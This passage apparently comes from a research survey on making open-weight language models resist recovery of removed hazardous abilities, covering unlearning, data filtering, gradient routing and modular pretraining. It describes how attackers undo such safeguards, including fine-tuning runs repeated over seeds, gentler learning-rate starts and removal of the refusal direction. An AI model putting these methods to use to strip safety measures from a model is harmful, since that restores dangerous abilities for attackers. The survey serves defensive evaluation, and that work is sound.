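Developers can try to make recovery harder, but they cannot make it impossible. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this as a last line of defence for models whose weights are public or leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. The aim is to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch, while everyone else can still fine-tune it for harmless work. The attacker might need more examples, more training steps, or both.

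One method lets a simulated attacker adapt the model during training, then adjusts the model so that the attacker does worse. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a BERT-style model, an older and much smaller kind of language model, from learning to identify people's gender, though the model could still classify their professions. Simply penalizing the harmful task, without a simulated attacker, did little to make that task harder to learn.

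### Rehearsing recovery

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied this idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. In each of 750 rounds, it fine-tunes copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and then changes the model itself to make such attacks less successful. The objective is

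$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term is high when the attack has worked, and the second is high when the model has lost other abilities. Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result 64 steps later would be very expensive. TAR therefore computes the correction on the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

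When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss high, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack but soon fell again. They got better results by training the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible after the attack.

They then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. TAR had lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to 35.2% on average, a recovery share of 0.17. For RMU, the share was 0.86. Some attacks on TAR still succeeded, particularly those that used LoRA. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and Che and colleagues found that it left the model barely able to write.

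Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest why rehearsal helps. Ordinary unlearning may quickly switch off the parts of the network that support a skill. Training no longer reaches these inactive parts, so they stay in the weights. Fine-tuning a copy on the forget set switches them back on, so unlearning can continue to erase them.

MUDMAN computes its unlearning updates on such a copy but applies only some of them to the main model. If unlearning would raise a weight but training on the retain set would lower it, MUDMAN leaves that weight unchanged. Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed a simplified version of TAR by 40%, and this filter accounted for most of that advantage. In the biology test, they allowed the MMLU score to fall by at most one point.

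The largest model in these experiments had only about a billion parameters. The researchers also tuned each method over hundreds of trials to resist the same fine-tuning procedure they used to score it. Their results therefore show how well MUDMAN can resist an attack its developer knows in advance, but a developer needs to know more than that before releasing a model.

### Distance and flatness

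Recovery might also be easy because unlearning barely changes the weights. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to around 50%. For several unlearning methods, further training on only the other photographs raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier never trained on the 500 photographs stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information left in the weights.

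The further a method had moved the weights from their original values, the better the model generally resisted recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried two ways of moving them further. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained photographs. The other rewards distance directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|,$$

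where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. Both methods resisted ten passes of fine-tuning much better than earlier ones, even when the training data included up to 100 of the forgotten photographs. They also had some of the lowest accuracies on ordinary test photographs. TAR added no resistance in this setting.

How far training moves a model's weights cannot fully explain why the model resists relearning, because reordering a network's neurons also moves its weights a long way without changing what it computes or how easily it relearns. A large distance is probably a sign that the training disturbed the stored information, but it may not be reliable once a developer optimizes for it.

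*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method that repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the weights would resemble those of an untrained network. This would also remove everything else the model knows, so the developer has to balance the blending against preserving useful abilities.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, instead try to make small changes to the weights matter less. They adapt sharpness-aware minimization, a technique that looks for weights whose neighbours perform about equally well:

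$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change that an attacker might make, and $\rho$ is the largest change considered. The training looks for weights that would still be forgetful after the worst small change. For small $\rho$, this is roughly the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|,$$

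so the method penalizes the steepness of the loss. If the steepness is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.01, the worst change raises the loss by about 0.04. Reducing the steepness to 0.5 cuts this to 0.005.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, and report that flattening the loss consistently improved resistance. But the guarantee covers only weights close to the released ones, and an attacker can move beyond them by training for longer or with a higher learning rate.

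### Weakening the gradients

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If the gradients for a forbidden subject were close to zero, training on it would change the weights very little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to achieve this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They use the model's gates, which control how much of a signal passes through a layer.

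In Llama and Qwen models, a gate with input $u$ computes $\phi(u) = u/(1 + e^{-u})$, and the gradient through it is proportional to the slope $\phi'(u)$. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$ but only about −0.0004 at $u = -10$. A gate with a very negative input therefore passes back almost no training signal.

The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on text about the forbidden subject to find which gates' inputs rise. It then trains the original weights to push those inputs below a negative threshold on text about that subject, suppress the model's current answers about it, and preserve the model's other abilities.

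The table shows scores after fine-tuning attacks on models with different defences, with lower scores meaning better resistance. The WMDP scores are accuracies after 125 updates. The TOFU tests start with a model that has never learned about a group of invented authors and train it for five passes over facts about them. The TOFU scores measure how much of the answers the model can then reproduce.

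| Test | No defence | RMU | NPO | NPO with sharpness-aware training | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Zephyr 7B | 65.4% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 38.5% | 34.1% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr 7B | 43.8% | 32.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 30.2% |
| TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B, attacker and developer use the same facts | 90.9% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% | 45.1% |
| TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B, attacker uses different facts | 90.9% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

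Gradient sealing did best in the biology test, but it beat RMU by less than one point. The attack used in that test also looks weak, since ten texts were enough to bring an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% in Łucki and colleagues' test. The two experiments differ in detail, but a test in which the RMU model stays at 35% is probably a poor guide to what a determined attacker could recover.

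The last row is the most discouraging, because a real developer does not know which facts an attacker will use. In that test, gradient sealing gave the largest Qwen model no protection, though it helped some smaller models. On Llama 3.2 1B, it cut the score from 16.3% to 12.4%. Even when both sides used the same facts, the largest Qwen model's score reached 96.1% at some stage of the attack while the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness.

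The gates were also far from fully closed. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average size of their slopes fell by only about 24% on the text used for the defence, and by 11% on ordinary text. Sondej and colleagues had earlier tried several ways of reducing the gradients available for relearning, but found that ordinary unlearning updates worked better. They tested these methods in a tiny model and mostly one at a time, so combinations may do better.

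### Repeating the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the fine-tuning attacks used to test TAR, with the original code and a later release of the defended model. The TAR researchers had reported that two of the attacks failed and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The most successful run of every attack raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's score. RepNoise also failed its own test when they shuffled the training data, which the original evaluation had kept in a single fixed order.

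Whether the attack succeeded also depended on how the fine-tuning began. The TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with smaller updates avoided this, and the attack then worked consistently. TAR may therefore have resisted some attacks by making a particular kind of training unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their penalty partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps.

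Qi and colleagues got more correct biology answers from an earlier release of the TAR model without changing its weights. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and graded its full written answers. The later release fixed this, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score had fallen from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU and from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

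### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences that train models to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. One was a version of TAR for refusals. The other, SEAM, arranges the gradients so that learning from harmful text damages the model's general abilities, which should make an attack self-defeating.

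Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights instead of fine-tuning. On requests from the BeaverTails benchmark, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, and from 13% to 85% for the same model without it. With TAR, the rate rose only from 5% to 26%. Starting the model's answer with a few compliant words was much less effective at this model size.

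These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it harmfully, so they overstate how often a single version would do so. When one version was chosen using a separate set of requests, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. TAR looks weaker on other benchmarks, though the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same search on HarmBench.

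SEAM is vulnerable to the removal of a direction because its defence acts on the updates that fine-tuning makes, and this attack makes none. If the harmful knowledge is still in the model, an attacker can recover it by any route the defence does not cover. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people running their own copy can alter prompts or activations with much less effort.

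Even among fine-tuning attacks, a defence trained against one set may work only against that set. The developer must choose the defence before releasing the model, and an attacker can then study the model and try different methods until one works. Kuo and colleagues added removal of the refusal direction to the attacks used in training, which lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%, although attackers can study the new defence too.

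This weakens Che and colleagues' case for using fine-tuning to predict how well adversarial prompts will work. Fine-tuning is a good proxy for other attacks when a model has no protection against it, but if a developer has trained the model to resist fine-tuning, a failed fine-tuning attack is weaker evidence that other attacks will fail.

### What a claim of resistance should state

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists tampering could likewise specify the attacker's tools and budget.

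The budget should include the number of examples, training steps and attempts, since an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result. The number of steps alone can make a defense sound stronger than it is. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments cost about $200. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims hundreds.

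A fair claim would also list the kinds of attack and the range of settings tested, and report the worst result as well as the average. *TamperBench* ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models because separate papers had used such different tests that their defences were hard to compare. Developers may start to train against a shared set of attacks, though, so outsiders still need to try attacks that the developers have not seen.

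Anyone claiming that a model's weights resist recovery should also report what the model can still do, including how well it writes and how it handles harmless questions near the forbidden subject. They should also report whether it can still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes, since a model that nobody can adapt loses much of the value of open weights. Li and colleagues tested this on three models with gradient sealing. After two passes of harmless training, the sealed models' losses were within 0.005 of those of the undefended models.

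The same standard should apply to the attacked model, but with some care. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model regains the forbidden ability and stays generally useful. This rules out attacks that just wreck the model, but someone who wants help only with virology may not mind if the model becomes bad at history.

Finally, developers should compare how much training it takes to recover the ability with how much it takes to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If recovery takes 500 steps and the other model needs 50,000 to reach the same score, the restricted model still saves the attacker 99% of the training, even if it resists recovery much better than earlier defences did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making the removal of a safeguard require something closer to full retraining than to a few steps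 of fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues could make this comparison directly only because their classifiers took little compute to retrain. For a large language model, a developer would need a second model trained without the relevant material, or at least a smaller pair of models from which to estimate the difference.

Estimates from small models may not carry over to large ones. The essay on tamper resistance found no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed for recovery changes with model size. Developers have published few tests of their own large models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with known reports of adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

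## Does an ability that was never trained in stay absent?

If a developer leaves a subject out of the pretraining data, there is no knowledge of it for later training to suppress or for an attacker to recover. But filters miss documents, and a model can also infer the missing facts, get them from a prompt or learn them through fine-tuning.

### From a blocklist to a trained model

Filtering starts with a definition of what to remove. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from the makers of WMDP, who had sorted biology papers into 24,453 with knowledge related to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from the first group that rarely occur in ordinary text, then dropped those that were also common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

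A simple program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The others could go to a second stage, where a small classifier estimated the probability that a document belonged to the unwanted subject. The researchers rejected anything above about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text. They then trained new models from random weights on what remained, repeating some of it so that each model trained on 550 billion tokens.

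In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier can keep many of the irrelevant ones from being removed. When the researchers set its threshold at 50%, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% for the blocklist alone. If 0.94% of the documents really were relevant, a filter that catches 98% of them would still miss about 77,000.

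Running both stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation for training, and about half of that went to generating examples for the classifier. The larger drawback is that the developer has to choose the subject before training. A developer who later finds another dangerous subject in the model would have to train the model again from the start, and each training run took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors.

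### What the filtered models knew

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* rejected every document with two or more blocked terms. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens and also used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The table compares the resulting models with an unfiltered one. The first WMDP column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

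| Filter | Documents removed (first stage, last stage) | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they stayed 9 to 10 points above chance, so they had either learned some of the subject or become good at taking tests. Further training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each and left the gap between them, so lack of practice with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

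The filters did little harm to general performance, although the strong one discarded nearly a tenth of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But their unfiltered model answered only 53% of the full WMDP biology test correctly, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the filters had less knowledge to keep out than they would in a stronger model.

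### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

The researchers tried to add the missing knowledge to the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on the papers that the filter was meant to exclude, which were also the source of the WMDP questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they had also applied circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting, to an unfiltered model. That model returned to its original score after a little of the same training.

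Fine-tuning on Wikipedia is better evidence of what the models had retained, because it teaches them almost nothing about the subject. It quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it. The filtered models' gains from the biology papers were therefore probably new learning.

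An attacker may not care about this distinction if teaching the model the ability takes little effort. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that someone who can run 100 can easily run a few thousand more. They claim resistance only against attackers who are short of good training text, and cite the more than $200,000 spent on WMDP as a sign of how expensive such text is. That figure probably overstates the cost of the text, because it also covers the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public collection of medical research. Text with truly dangerous details would presumably be harder to find.

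The researchers also tried to strengthen the filtering by training the models on papers rewritten to contain false biology. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' WMDP scores. Even incorrect biology may have exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses.

### Filtering experiments at Anthropic and after

A filtering experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Except for a simple search for listed names, they rated each method by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but cost too much to run on all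 the data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the original model's margin above chance. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the margin on multiple choice and 84% when answers were scored separately, though the models and questions differed. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly at the chosen threshold, and maths results were noisy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost points.

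They also found that a good F1 score can be misleading. When they added Sonnet as a second check on what the small classifier flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents used to rate the classifiers differed too much from real pretraining text.

Filtering whole documents may also be too coarse. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not train on predicting them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

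The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, and both became more effective as the models grew.

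Rathi and Radford then measured how much fine-tuning the models needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reported that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over post-training methods. One reason may be that O'Brien and colleagues discarded a lot of harmless text to miss very little of the text they wanted to remove, while Rathi and Radford balanced the two kinds of error. The two teams also measured recovery differently.

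Outsiders know much less about filtering in the largest models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien found it hard to reconcile the positive results from the *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic teams with OpenAI's negative ones.

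### A new copy of an unlearned model

A developer with a trained model can approximate filtering without labelling all of its data by unlearning the ability and then training a new model to imitate the unlearned one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested why the new model is necessary. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically.

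The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model when both were fine-tuned on it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same predictions, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with a bilingual model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The new model, called the student, trains to minimize

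$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This quantity is zero when the student gives every next token the same probability as the teacher does. The text $x$ can include Korean, so nobody has to filter it out. MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods, trains the teacher to give all tokens about the same probability in Korean text, and the student learns to make the same predictions. Any knowledge of Korean that remains in the teacher's weights but does not affect its predictions cannot pass to the student.

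The result depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. In a similar experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After unlearning with MaxEnt, the teacher had 1.3% accuracy on the unwanted problems and 80% on the others. With RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, the researchers used a damaged copy of the unlearned model as the student:

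$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ controls the damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 combined with a random value of 0.20 becomes 0.212. Most of the change here comes from shrinking the original weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking alone can work. They then trained the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model until the copy regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities meant to be kept, or until the training data ran out. More damage slowed relearning of the removed ability but took longer to repair.

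At its strongest setting, this method roughly matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But this result comes from small models with artificial tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

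A developer that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller, cheaper one could run unlearning first at little extra cost. The unlearned ability would then be harder to restore than after unlearning alone.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

To test whether a filtered model could use knowledge missing from its weights, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about biological threats. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so filtering had kept out facts about the subject but not the ability to understand text about it.

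Circuit breaking can help here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the facts come from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. They also withstood worked examples and altered activations better than models with filtering alone. The two methods therefore protect against different attacks. But fine-tuning can undo the circuit breaking, and the model can then get the facts from the abstract. No model in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

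An agent with a search engine can find such passages itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this limits what training-time restrictions can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model would add little. This is a good argument when one page contains the answer, but it is weaker when the task is to find, understand and combine dozens of papers, which a capable agent may do much better than a novice.

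For a closed model, the ability to use supplied facts can be helpful. A developer could filter a subject out of the training data, then connect the model to a database on that subject only for trusted users. Without such a database, as Anthropic points out, a developer that relies on filtering has to train two models to offer versions with and without the knowledge.

### Reasoning from permitted knowledge

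A reader of O'Brien's post objected that a model might reconstruct forbidden knowledge from general physics and chemistry, with help from hints in news articles and fiction. If so, a developer could prevent this only by removing much of the model's scientific knowledge or its ability to reason. Another reader thought a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very intelligent.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. A model cannot deduce an arbitrary fact, such as a founding date, or the many laboratory results that nobody could predict without doing the experiment. But it may be able to derive a chemical principle or an engineering method, especially if it has plenty of time and can test its ideas.

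*Deep Ignorance* is weak evidence on this point because WMDP mainly tests factual knowledge and the models were small base models that had not been trained to reason at length. Rathi and Radford's models were even smaller. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice, and how this changes with scale. A better test would give a strong reasoning model, trained on filtered data, a long time to work on the missing subject without search. Researchers could then compare it with an unfiltered model on tasks as well as factual questions.

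### Hacking, toxicity and refusals

Hacking is hard to filter out because it depends on ordinary programming. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that can trace a crash through a large program and fix it already has much of the skill needed to exploit the flaw. Removing that skill too would make the model much less useful. O'Brien thinks it is plausibly hard to separate offensive hacking from other software engineering, but had expected the same problem with biology and thinks filtering is worth trying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

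Filtering also does little against harmful behaviour that requires no rare knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used filtering as one part of a method for building safety into a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from that work, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

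O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Any model that can write fluently can write an insult. Maini and colleagues had proposed that models sometimes need to encounter harmful text to learn to avoid producing it.

Removing a subject does not always make refusal training harder. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The placeholder model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical ones. The document-filtered model refused almost as many non-medical questions as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model had learned to recognize unfamiliar text. It could tell medicine from everything else but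 had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. It would therefore probably be easier to teach such a model to refuse a whole missing subject than one part of it.

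## Can one model hold an ability for some users and lack it for others?

Data filtering removes an ability for every user, so a developer that also wants to serve vaccine researchers has to train a second model, and each further filtered subject requires more versions. Classifiers avoid the need for extra models, but they leave the whole ability in the weights behind the public service, as with Fable and Mythos. Several research groups have therefore tried to train each dangerous ability into its own part of the network. The developer can then run that part only for authorised users, or delete it before releasing the weights.

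### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing which weights each text may change. Training works backwards through the network to find out how each activation affected the loss, and gradient routing puts a mask on the signals that pass back:

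$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the sum covers every quantity $u$ that the network computes directly from the activation $v$. The signal passes as usual when $\alpha_{vu}$ is 1 and stops when it is 0. The mask differs from text to text, and it affects only what the model learns from a text, not the model's output on it.

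Cloud and colleagues used a method called gradient routing to remove an ability. They added extra neurons to some layers, trained the model so that the unwanted text mainly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. They first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands as unwanted. When every unwanted story was labelled, leaving them all out of the training data made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving out the labelled stories did, though the model also got worse at other stories.

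Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labelled stories make the extra neurons good at predicting text about forests. Those neurons then help predict the unlabelled forest stories too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. With filtering, every missed story trains the whole model. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single activation, and that activation also came to represent Oregon and Sacramento.

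They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons worsened the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired the model with a little ordinary training. They then retrained it on two documents from the WMDP biology forget set. Its loss on that set was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. The removal was therefore selective, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

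### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) moves the mask from the activations to the gradients. Masking activations also disturbs the training of other weights and still lets some of the unwanted knowledge into them. On text containing that knowledge, selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the shared weights. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer for biology. The shared weights ran on every text, while the use of the reserved weights depended on the text's label.

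| Label of the text | Does the reserved part run? | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Only the reserved part |
| Another subject | No | Only the shared weights |
| None, or an uncertain one | Yes | Both |

The researchers set the reserved part of the 254-million-parameter model to zero, then fine-tuned the model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one whose training data also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million.

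Selective gradient masking also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, by about as much as cutting its training by 5%. This weakness may account for some of the slow relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good at general text. The two relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages.

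One study measured how well the reserved part of a model absorbs text that the labels missed, using small models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved part was removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak into the shared weights was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the missed text. It shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

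### Several modules in one model

Both experiments removed a single subject. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, presented gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which gives each of several subjects its own module. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons known as an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small one for each restricted subject:

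$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core, which always runs, so $m_1 = 1$. Each other $E_i$ is a module, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In the table, "core" also covers the attention components and all other weights the subjects share.

| Training text | What runs | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, and with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ one module chosen at random | Everything that runs |
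| On a restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module every time, and the core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |
| Unlabelled (in one experiment) | The core and all modules | Everything |

In the main experiment, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so half of the virology batches also updated the shared weights. GRAM's design therefore doesn't guarantee that virology knowledge stays out of those weights, and experiments are needed to test whether the separation works.

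### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure an ability by how well a model predicts text on the subject. Raw losses are hard to compare, because the last small improvements take far more training than the first ones. They therefore convert each loss into the amount of training that an ordinary model would need to reach it. For each subject, they fit a curve to the loss of a baseline model, trained on all the data, after $s$ steps:

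$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0.$$

The compute ratio of a model with loss $\ell$ is $L^{-1}(\ell)$ divided by the same quantity for the finished baseline.

Suppose $A = 10$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, finishing with a loss of 3.98. If another model has a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached after about 5,000 steps, that model's compute ratio is 0.5. A loss of 5.01 gives a ratio of 0.1. A model that matches the baseline's final loss has a ratio of 1, and a model with a lower loss has a ratio above 1.

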